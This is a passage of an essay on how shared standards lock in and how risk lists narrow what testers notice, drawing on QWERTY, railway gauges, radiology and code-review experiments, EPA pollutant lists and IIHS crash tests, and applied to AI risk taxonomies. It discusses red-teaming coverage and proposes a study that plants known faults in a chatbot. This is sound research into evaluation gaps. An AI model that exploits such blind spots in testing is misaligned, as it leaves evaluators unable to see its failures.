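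Two players with numbers between 5 and 6 would both be better off if they switched together, but each waits for the other. Farrell and Saloner predicted this excess inertia.

Over 1,913 games, most subjects followed when they should have. Among players with numbers between 3 and 6, 90% switched if the other player had already switched, and 92% stayed if the other had stayed. Subjects were more reluctant to lead. In a second version of the game, a player who switched alone got only half of θ. Players with numbers above 7 led 92% of the time in the first version but 71% in the second, although in theory nearly all of them should have led in both.

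Talking helped in a session with 20 students, where players could first send each other a non-binding message. Pairs who both announced a switch nearly always made it. Heggedal and colleagues also studied two possible government remedies, compensating leaders whom nobody followed and subsidising a joint move. Both made the outcome less efficient. If this holds outside the laboratory, a meeting where AI developers say which risk list they prefer may do more good than paying them to adopt a new one.

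### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known historical example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriters jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys until the machine jammed less, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were bringing out other layouts. The home row of one, the Ideal, had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

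Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. Typists couldn't easily relearn a keyboard, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David concludes that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

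David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard comes mostly from a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) answered in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), they describe their search for the Navy report, which several academics had cited. The Library of Congress and the Navy's own library couldn't find it, and Liebowitz and Margolis finally got a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International.

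The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so some of that group's early progress counted as starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose the typists. And according to Earle Strong, who ran a later keyboard trial, Dvorak, who owned the patent, was himself in charge of the Navy experiment.

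The experiment in Dvorak's favour was bad, and nobody should rely on the ten-day figure. QWERTY is probably still a little worse for today's typists, but not by enough to make relearning worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that give Dvorak an advantage of 2–6% at most, and Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, puts it at about 10%. Puffert, who reports these estimates and was David's research assistant for the 1985 article, accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

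QWERTY suited the typists of the 1870s better than Dvorak's layout would have. In Sholes's machine, the metal bars that printed the letters hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) report how often letters on neighbouring bars occur one after the other in a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words. This happens 146 times with QWERTY and would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident nor an inferior standard for its time, and they think economists should stop using it as the model case of path dependence.

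Typewriters with a different mechanism had taken over by the early 1900s, but the keyboard layout stayed. A risk list could likewise suit the chatbots of its first year very well and still be in use after the systems have changed.

Buyers in the 1890s could have compared QWERTY with the Ideal, but not with Dvorak's layout, which was decades away. Liebowitz and Margolis infer from the fierce competition among manufacturers that QWERTY won on merit. Puffert replies that they did not address David's point about who taught typing. It is clearer why QWERTY persists today: typists have already learned it, and the machines are no longer an obstacle. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak's layout, but he doubted that many people would use it.

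### Railway gauge

More than half of the world's railway routes use track 4 feet 8.5 inches wide. Puffert traces this to George Stephenson, an English engineer who had worked on a coal tramway of that width near Newcastle. He used the same width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early railways in Europe and North America. If a rival team that proposed 5 feet 6 inches had won the contract, most of the world's trains might now run on wider track.

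Many engineers today would choose a wider railway gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. So the gauge that won, like QWERTY, was probably somewhat worse, but not by enough to matter much.

Having several gauges cost far more. Early railway builders mostly wanted to serve their own region and didn't foresee long-distance traffic. Some chose wide track in the 1830s and 1840s because it left room for stronger locomotives, and others later chose narrow track because it allowed tighter curves in the mountains. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use. Railways there converted quickly once long-distance traffic grew, partly because companies merged into larger systems and independent ones cooperated. Spain still has its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Every country that settled on a single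 gauge settled on one of the earliest gauges.

This history shows lock-in, but it is also a good argument for agreeing early. If the builders of the 1830s had settled on almost any single gauge, they would have spared their successors most of the expense. People who want one common risk list could likewise argue that it would prevent test results that nobody can compare. The analogy is limited, though, because trains can still run on slightly narrow track, whereas a test built from an incomplete list may miss a failure altogether.

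### British coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried coal on Britain's railways. Larger wagons were more efficient, but the stations, sidings and unloading equipment suited small ones. The small wagons remained in use until after the Second World War.

Economic historians disagree about how bad this was. Van Vleck argued that small wagons made sense because customers could order coal in small amounts and avoid expensive deliveries by road. Scott found that few customers benefited from this, and estimated that replacing the wagons and related equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. Van Vleck's estimate of the savings is lower largely because it assumes that the wagons would have kept the same owners and rules. Puffert, who describes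 the dispute, treats those arrangements as part of the problem.

Coal mines and other private firms owned many of the wagons. The law required the railways to carry even outdated ones at set rates or pay the owners high compensation. Replacing the wagons would also have saved the railways little until most of the old ones were gone, so no company gained much by starting. The government removed both obstacles when it nationalised the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

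This is the most convincing example of harmful lock-in among the four cases. The loss was large, Veblen had complained about it in print thirty years before it ended, and the country still didn't act. It may be an example of the avoidable market failure that Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody has documented. Puffert doesn't claim this, because Scott didn't work out whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the law.

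The railways would have received most of the savings, but other people owned the wagons. Similarly, in AI testing, the public would gain most from a new category in a risk list, but developers would pay for the extra tests.

### VHS and Betamax

JVC's VHS and Sony's Betamax, two incompatible home video systems, competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. VHS won, although Betamax had come out first. Video shops stocked more films for whichever system had more users, and new buyers chose the system with more films. Many people believed Betamax had the better picture, and Arthur used the contest to illustrate how a market might pick the worse technology.

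A study by Cusumano and colleagues, which Puffert summarises, found that this loop existed but began too late to explain why VHS won. VHS was already well ahead when film rental took off. Its early lead came from business decisions. JVC shared the system with other manufacturers, they quickly built large factories, and VHS tapes ran longer than early Betamax cassettes, which couldn't hold a whole American football game. Shops and manufacturers then backed VHS because they saw others backing it.

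Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win mostly to its longer playing time and present good evidence that Betamax wasn't the better system for home users. Liebowitz later added that the larger VHS cassette had a lasting advantage, since for any given playing time the tape could run faster and give a better picture. If so, the first product lost to one that was at least as good, and buyers could check for themselves by trying to record a game. The feedback from rentals did help drive Betamax off the market. VHS in turn gave way to the DVD, whose makers had agreed on a common format before selling it.

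### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Laboratory groups seldom settle on the worse platform, but economic historians can point to standards that outlived their usefulness. One reason for the difference is that laboratory subjects see the payoffs on a screen, so they can tell which platform is better. Hossain and Morgan consider this an advantage of experiments, because nobody can dispute afterwards which platform was inferior, as people still do with keyboards. Early adopters of a list of AI risks have no payoffs to compare, and would need to know which list will cover more of the failures that turn up over the next few years.

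An experiment by Brindisi and colleagues, which Heggedal and colleagues compare with their own, comes closer to this. Its players were unsure how good the options were, rather than what the other players preferred, and one player's move had much less influence on the next. This weaker influence could slow both the spread of a bad first list and the move to a better one.

Laboratory subjects also have no installed base. They can change platform every few minutes without losing anything, whereas a typist who switches gives up years of practice and a city council gives up its old scores. The coal-wagon gauge and the keyboard layout lasted because of this kind of investment, which the experiments leave out.

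The historical cases have a different weakness: economists picked them because they are striking. David admitted in 1985 that his story was only an illustration and didn't establish how much of the world works that way. His critics Liebowitz and Margolis also picked their examples in *Typing Errors*, such as Windows replacing DOS and personal computers replacing mainframes. Neither side took a random sample of standards and counted how many survived the arrival of something better, so the cases don't show how common lock-in is. They suggest that a large and lasting loss is unusual, since the coal wagons are the only case where keeping a worse standard in use clearly caused one.

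Some losses may be impossible to find in this way. Robin Cowan argued that the design now standard in nuclear power stations won because engineers had already developed it for submarines and the US government wanted to quickly show a peaceful use of nuclear power. Engineers then kept improving it, and the alternatives never had the same chance. Some of them might have been better, but they don't have decades of operating records to prove it. Historians of AI testing would have the same difficulty judging a risk list if nobody had ever written tests for it.

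### A missing category has no seller

In the contests over keyboards and video recorders, the losing side had a product and somebody who wanted to sell it. Dvorak spent forty years promoting his layout, and Sony had every reason to promote Betamax's strengths to customers. Even critics of the winner could point to an alternative whose performance they could measure, in words per minute or hours of tape.

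No company loses sales when a hazard list leaves out sycophancy. The users a flattering chatbot misleads are scattered, and most have never heard of the list.

A missing category can still find supporters. Researchers build careers on describing new kinds of failure, and a company that sells safety tests could advertise a test its competitors lack. Both have to notice the failure first. Dvorak could easily see the QWERTY layout he set out to improve, but a researcher who wants to add a category usually needs examples of the failure, and most people paid to look for failures work from the existing list.

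## Experiments on how a list changes what people notice

Psychologists have studied something close to narrowing since the 1970s. In the early experiments, people judged how much a list had left out. In later ones, experts searched material such as computer code or a chest scan, and researchers recorded what they missed.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, much as a hazard taxonomy sorts harms into categories. In 1978, the Oregon psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used one to test whether people notice missing branches. They asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each cause on the diagram. They describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

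The full chart had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a catch-all, "All Other Problems". Two other groups of students saw charts with only three of the named causes and the same catch-all. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

Students with the full chart attributed 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to the catch-all. Students whose chart lacked the three named causes should therefore have put about 46.8%, the sum of all four, in the catch-all, but they put 14.0% there. The psychologists then repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

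| Who saw a short chart | People | Causes removed | Catch-all should have been | Catch-all was | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The first group of students answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. They gave 43.2% to the battery and 14.0% to the catch-all. If they had completely forgotten the missing causes and scaled up the remaining ones to total 100%, they would have given 43.2% and 12.8%.

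Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since when the same causes were missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students only 16%. But only 16 mechanics saw the short chart and 13 saw the full one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

The "should have been" figures are also only other people's estimates, which nobody checked against records of real breakdowns. Students who saw the full chart blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while mechanics who saw it blamed the battery for 41%. So the experiment shows that people's answers depend on which causes the chart names, but not that the full chart gave more accurate answers.

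Naming a cause separately may make it seem more important. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that the same set of problems seemed about 30% more important when a chart of possible causes split it into two branches. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. If risk lists work the same way, a taxonomy with two categories for weapons and one for privacy would make weapons look more important than a taxonomy with one of each would, regardless of the actual danger.

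A second study found the same neglect of missing causes, and also that people with a short chart thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This second effect may matter more to a buyer than the share of failures people assign to each cause. A city council could think chatbots are safer after reading a list of three hazards than after reading a list of twelve.

Participants in these experiments made estimates rather than searching for faults, but people can use estimates to decide where to search. If a head of testing divided 100 days according to the first group's answers, everything outside the three named causes would get 14 days, compared with 47 days for the same problems if the division followed answers based on the full chart.

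### Why the catch-all category stays small

A 1988 experiment found the same neglect even among hospitality managers judging their own line of work. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo gave them a fault tree with twelve causes on one branch, or a version with six of those causes removed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, very little of the removed causes' probability moved to the "all other" category.

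One possible explanation is that people reasonably treat an expert's chart as evidence and assume that it includes everything important, so they keep the catch-all category small. If this were the reason, the makers of a risk list could fix the problem by stating plainly what they left out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues found, for instance, that people thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes, which actually killed about 11 times as many. The words "all other problems" bring few examples to mind, so the category seems small. The other is ambiguity about where a problem belongs. A corroded battery cable might belong under the battery or the starting system, and if the chart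 has no branch for the starting system, people may file the cable under the battery.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was, had people come up with causes, and had people sort causes into categories. Availability was the general cause of the neglect, and ambiguity added to it when the tree's designers couldn't write clear categories. People had firm ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but these caused none of the neglect.

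A disclaimer probably won't do much, since the students in 1978 had one in their instructions. Tighter definitions should reduce the part of the effect that comes from ambiguity. In a safety test, though, they can also exclude a harmful answer, as AILuminate's definition of self-harm did in the case of the man who stopped taking his blood thinner.

Having people think of unlisted causes before they estimate is a natural remedy for overlooking them, but asking for many may work less well than asking for a few. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports an experiment in which people who had to generate many reasons for a failure gave a lower share to the catch-all than people who generated only a few. Thinking of many reasons was hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare.

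This applied mainly to people who knew little about the subject. People who knew more based their judgments on the reasons they recalled, so making a longer list of their own should help them. They were also less biased to begin with, although they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. A team leader who wants novices to take unlisted risks seriously might do better to ask each of them for two examples than for fifteen. These studies didn't test this with AI testers. The fifteen examples may also be more useful to the leader, even if listing them leaves the novices believing that there is nothing left to find.

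### Telling reviewers what to look for

Researchers can test this more directly with software, because they can plant a fault and see who finds it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

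Some reviewers got no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these groups also had to work through a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 items, including one for each planted flaw, and the shorter one had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
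| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws, detection rose from 12% without instructions to 54% with them, which is about four and a half times as high. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues describe is a ratio of odds. The effect is still large for one short instruction. The checklists added no significant improvement, even though they practically named the flaws.

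This suggests that putting privacy on a list of risks would lead testers to find many more privacy failures, with little need for subcategories. It also suggests that testers can miss many failures when a risk is left off the list.

When Braz and colleagues asked the reviewers without instructions why they had missed the password leak, nine said that they had concentrated on things other than security. One had been improving the structure and readability of the code. These reviewers had no official list, but their habits about what a code review is for directed their attention much as a list would. Similarly, testers who stop using a risk taxonomy may just look for whatever they usually look for, rather than search more widely.

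Three of them also said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This would be a sensible division of labour in a company that had a separate assessment.

The experiment can't show whether the security instructions made people miss other problems, because the code had no others to miss. Both flaws in it were on the checklists, and Braz and colleagues had removed other design faults beforehand so that they would not confuse the results.

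Older studies of checklists give a little evidence on whether a list narrows what people notice. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which students found more problems when they used a checklist, and three that found no significant difference. If checklists usually narrowed attention severely, people who used them should have found fewer problems in total. But a checklist might help people find more of the listed problems and make them miss just as many unlisted ones, which would leave the total unchanged.

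### The gorilla in the lung scan

Many radiology experiments measure what people miss when they are looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on it.

In the most famous of these experiments, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules (small abnormal growths) in five sets of chest scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists spent an average of almost six seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and that eye tracking showed 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

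Finding a gorilla has no medical importance, so Williams and colleagues used real disease. They asked 50 radiologists to check a series of scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes.

Naming a target also helps people find lesions in brain scans. In a study of 60 patients with known lesions, specialists who read the scans in the ordinary way missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

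What people are looking for partly determines which unexpected things they miss. In laboratory tests, people who follow black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they follow the white shapes. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so Drew's experiment may exaggerate how often radiologists miss things in general. The breast mass lay outside the chest wall, away from where the radiologists were searching.

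If something similar holds for chatbots, testers who work on weapons would be fairly likely to notice an unlisted failure that resembles a weapons failure, such as instructions for picking a lock. They would be less likely to notice sycophancy about medication, which looks nothing like a weapons failure. Testers would then be most likely to miss the failures least like the existing entries, which are also the hardest for list makers to think of.

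Experience offers only limited protection against missing the unexpected. All 25 people without medical training missed Drew's gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better. But in a survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, only 34 noticed a different gorilla, and experience made little difference. Hults and colleagues think training may help mainly by teaching people to expect more things. Knowledge clearly helped in the car experiments, where a mechanic who knows that starter motors fail can remember them when asked to estimate. The radiologists had no such knowledge to draw on, since their training hadn't taught them to expect gorillas.

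### With and without a task

Most of the experiments had no comparison group, so their results are weaker evidence for narrowing than they may seem. Twenty of 24 radiologists missed the gorilla while looking for nodules, but nobody knows how many would have missed it with no target in mind. Some might have searched more widely, and others might have looked for nodules anyway, as the code reviewers looked for untidy code.

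Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and surgical trainees a video of an operation with a swab near the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle, neither of which should have been there. Some viewers had to count the movements of two instruments, while the others just watched.

| | Noticed the swab at the edge | Noticed the suture in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Counted instrument movements (39 people) | 8% | 90% |
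| Just watched (34 people) | 47% | 91% |

This is probably the best evidence for narrowing among the medical experiments. The counting task made people much worse at noticing things away from their work, but it didn't affect how well they noticed things in the middle of it. More than half of those who just watched also missed the swab.

Three other experiments tested navigation aids for surgeons. In the first, Dixon and colleagues had surgeons and trainees steer a small camera through a model of a head. Those who saw outlines of important arteries and nerves on their screens steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 who worked without the outlines. In another experiment, by Marcus and colleagues, nine of ten people without guidance noticed a surgical clip that shouldn't have been there, but only two to four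 of ten did in each of the four groups with guidance.

Critics fear that a shared risk list will act much like a guide that makes people better at the assigned job and worse at noticing everything else. But guides don't always have this effect. In a second experiment, Dixon's group gave everyone the same navigation information, either on the main screen or on a separate one. People who saw it on the main screen noticed the screw less often (32% against 60%), though hardly anyone in either group noticed the nerve. Hughes-Hallett's group also tested outlines on the screen and found that they made no difference.

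Hughes-Hallett's group prefers workload as the explanation. Their viewers only had to watch, whereas Dixon's had to operate the equipment and keep it in line with a camera. If this is right, the length of a risk list matters less than the work it requires. A list on the wall that testers glance at now and then might do no harm, but a contract requiring 1,000 prompts in every category could leave them no attention for anything else.

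### When the named organ made no difference

Another experiment found no narrowing in what people noticed. Williams and colleagues gave radiologists abdominal scans and told some that the patients were donating a liver and others that they were donating a kidney. Both groups saw scans with abnormal livers and scans with abnormal kidneys. The radiologists searched the organ they had been led to think about more thoroughly, but did not find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities. On average, they found 44% of all the abnormalities.

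The most likely reason is that radiologists know they are responsible for the whole image. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that they normally have to report incidental findings, which are problems other than the one that prompted the scan. They train to detect these findings, often have a search routine for them, and can be sued if they miss an important one. The repeated abnormalities may also have alerted them, since finding a damaged liver gives a radiologist a reason to check the next one.

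Hults and colleagues would not count this as a clean test of inattentional blindness, because the radiologists may have expected problems in both organs. They require that the object be completely unexpected, that people can do their task without noticing it, and that researchers measure noticing directly. Many of the studies they reviewed don't meet these conditions, often because a person who spots one strange object starts looking for others.

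That matters for a theory of attention but less for safety testing, because a missed tumour harms the patient whatever the cause. The weakness of the strict definition is useful for testing, because if people stop being blind to unexpected things once they know to watch for them, an organisation can change what its testers expect. A chatbot tester whose job includes reporting any bad answer, listed or not, is like the radiologists with the liver scans. An annotator who must mark answers strictly by a written policy, as in AILuminate, is more like the surgeon counting instrument movements.

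### From one reader to a team of AI testers

All these experiments tested people individually on short tasks, usually lasting minutes. A testing team works for years, and its members don't all look at the same thing. If one tester counts instruments and another watches the edge of the picture, the team may see both the suture and the swab. Hults and colleagues suggest something like this for hospitals, where a second reviewer with a different goal could check the same images. Unlike the subjects of a half-hour experiment, the team can also learn from complaints and accidents.

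A team can also make the problem worse. A shared list gives every member the same targets, so a second tester is likely to miss the same problems as the first. The team may then set its budget based on what it found last year. The experiments therefore give a plausible cause of narrowing in individuals, but they can't show how much of it persists in a company, or whether it fades as people gain experience with a system.

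In AI red teaming, Feffer and colleagues came closest to testing how a list changes what people notice, in an experiment with reworded instructions and an automated attacker, but they counted successful attacks, not how many different kinds of failure were found with each version of the instructions.

An automated attacker may not behave like a radiologist. It doesn't get tired, and a developer can run it again with a different list, or with none, for only the cost of computing. But an attacker that follows its instructions exactly could narrow its search more than any human would, because it has no professional duty to report anything unexpected it finds. The experiments on people don't show which of these differences matters more.

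Researchers could use the software study's practical design to find out. They could train a chatbot to have several known faults, only some of which resemble entries on a risk list, then compare what human testers or automated attackers find when given the list, a single broad instruction or no list. Braz and colleagues recruited their reviewers online by promising a $5 donation to charity for each completed review, so such a study need not cost much.

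Planting the faults would also avoid a problem with scoring, because the researchers would already know which faults were there. In an ordinary red-teaming exercise, someone has to decide which answers count as failures, and a judge who uses the same list as the testers may miss the same failures.

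## What long-used hazard lists did to testing in other fields

Regulators, insurers and doctors have used shared lists for decades, long enough for people to check what the lists left out. Four cases are well documented: lists of water pollutants, car crash tests, computer intruders' methods and mental disorders. None of these cases was an experiment, so in each one something other than the list could explain what testers missed.

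### Water pollutants

In 1975 several environmental groups sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the two sides negotiated a list of toxic chemicals as part of a settlement. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1976), the settlement covered 65 chemicals and categories of chemicals from 21 industries. The EPA also promised to spend $20 million over three years studying the chemicals' effects and how to control them. The parties therefore settled the list before much of the research was done. Congress wrote the list into the Clean Water Act in 1977.

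Some of the 65 entries were too broad to test for. "Chlorinated benzenes", for example, covers hundreds of compounds, and no test detects the whole group. According to EPA's *Toxic and Priority Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act*, the agency therefore drew up a second list in 1977, with 129 specific "priority pollutants". It kept every chemical that the first list named individually. It chose among the rest based on whether laboratories had a reference sample to test against, whether the chemical had turned up in water at least 2.5% of the time, and whether American companies made a lot of it. These rules were practical, but they could leave out a dangerous chemical because nobody had looked for it or could measure it yet.

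In 1981 the EPA removed three chemicals, two of them at the request of the manufacturer DuPont, and it has added none. The EPA calls parts of both lists outdated, and they still include pesticides that American companies stopped making many years ago.

The Clean Water Act lets the EPA regulate any pollutant, listed or not. *More Action Is Needed to Protect Water Resources From Unmonitored Hazardous Chemicals* (2014) is an EPA Office of Inspector General audit of what sewage plants release into rivers and lakes. It found that about 300 chemicals the EPA classed as hazardous waste were not on the agency's list of priority pollutants. Some EPA and state staff told the auditors that plants didn't have to monitor a chemical if it wasn't on the list. Some wrongly believed that a discharge permit could not include an unlisted chemical.

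Those answers are direct evidence of narrowing, but the audit's numbers are harder to interpret. The auditors identified 207 large discharges of hazardous chemicals into sewers, and the plants' permits required monitoring for only 28 of them (14%). Some of the 207 may have involved listed chemicals, so the figure doesn't show that the permits omitted the other discharges because their chemicals weren't listed.

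Being on the list often did little to get a chemical monitored, either. In EPA Region 9, sewage plants monitored an average of more than 104 toxic chemicals each, while plants in the other regions averaged fewer than four. Of the 194 plants in the country that monitored acrolein, a highly hazardous priority pollutant, 193 were in Region 9. Every region had the same national list, so something else must explain most of that difference, though Region 9's staff couldn't say what.

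The EPA also had something like a catch-all category. In the 1980s it found that some sewage plants' discharges were toxic despite controls on specific chemicals, so it introduced a test of whether the wastewater as a whole is toxic. EPA staff repeatedly described this test to the auditors as a backup for finding hazardous chemicals. But only 4,399 of the country's 14,241 plants had to report results in 2011, and the EPA's database had results from 1,992, although some plants may have done the test without anyone entering the data. The agency also had no automatic way to notice when a plant failed the test.

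The list seems to have influenced scientists outside the United States too. Sixteen priority pollutants belong to a family of several hundred compounds called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, and earlier studies of the family focused on those sixteen. *Alkylated Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbons Are the Largest Contributor* reports that in the topsoil of one Chinese coalfield, related compounds outside the sixteen made up the largest share.

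But scientists can stay focused on familiar chemicals even without an official list. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, counted the chemicals covered by 119,636 articles in 78 journals from 2000 to 2009. Copper came first, with 9,573 articles. Thirteen chemicals that the EPA had named in 2006 as most in need of research had a combined total of 352 links to articles. The EPA's announcement made little difference, since the thirteen averaged 36 links a year before it and 39 a year after.

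Grandjean and colleagues blame habit, cautious funders and cheap instruments, since a common laboratory machine can measure metals easily. Iron, manganese and aluminium were among the twelve most studied chemicals even though they are not priority pollutants. The EPA's thirteen chemicals also show that a list doesn't necessarily attract attention if nobody has to use it.

Lock-in is easier to establish here than narrowing. According to Common Dreams, Congress had told the EPA to update the toxic pollutant list as new data appeared. Another EPA office kept a much longer list of hazardous chemicals. In 2023 the Center for Biological Diversity and another group petitioned the agency to add 1,000 pollutants to the toxic pollutant list, citing more than 300 scientific reports.

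One plausible reason for the delay is that adding a pollutant to the list creates work for states. Since 1987, they have had to adopt numerical limits for listed toxic pollutants once the EPA publishes criteria for them. The EPA considers a wider range of chemicals when it sets limits for whole industries, so the old list doesn't control all of its work.

### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes safety ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. This kind of crash bypasses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal collisions. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side only, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger.

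In response to the test, thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side instead of the driver's side. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin.

| SUV | Rating on the passenger's side | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
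|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost the same |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more |

With the bumper covers off, the Rogue and the RAV4 each looked different on the left and right sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, so an inspector couldn't have found their weakness without crashing them. The Encore instead lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

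The engineers also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did nearly as well as on the driver's side. According to IIHS, this is because countries that drive on the left run this test on the side where the passenger sits in American cars, so manufacturers who sell worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

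This is the cleanest evidence in any of the four fields. The RAV4 was about equally strong on both sides in the older type of crash, which testers somewhere had run on each side. In the newer type, which testers had run only on the driver's side, the same model was much weaker on the passenger side. If Toyota had simply cared less about passengers, the older test should have shown a gap too. Two cars are a small sample, but it is hard to think of a better explanation than that Toyota strengthened the sides it expected to be tested.

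Without the small-overlap test, manufacturers would probably have strengthened neither side, so this is not quite a case of narrowing. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. A passenger in a 2015 RAV4 may have been no worse off than in an older one. But a buyer who saw the good rating could easily have assumed it applied to both front seats.

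IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017, five years after the original test. Cars now needed a good or acceptable result on that side to win the institute's top award, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good (Autoblog, 2017). Five of seven small SUVs were rated good the following April (FenderBender, 2018). These were different vehicles from the seven in the 2016 study, so the figures don't show how much any model improved. IIHS (2017) let manufacturers submit video and data from their own crash tests so that it could rate more cars, and planned occasional tests to check them.

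Some other gaps lasted much longer. In a history of its ratings, IIHS (2025) notes that its first frontal test, from 1995, had a dummy only in the driver's seat, and that IIHS didn't add one in the back seat until 2022. In 2019 it began testing whether cars brake automatically for pedestrians, but only in daylight. It added a night test three years later, after finding that most systems worked badly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

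### A catalogue of intruders' methods

IIHS could measure what its test had left out by crashing the other side of the car. Computer security firms can't do this, because nobody has a full list of the ways an intruder might behave. The closest thing to one is ATT&CK, a free attack taxonomy from the American nonprofit MITRE. Version 11 has 191 techniques, grouped under 14 goals such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. MITRE includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified in real attacks, so the newest methods may be missing.

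Security companies label their detection rules with techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, which helps customers understand what an alarm means. Many people also score products by how many techniques they "cover". In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had installed. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found 19 companies that mentioned ATT&CK in their advertising, and examined whether coverage was a good measure of security.

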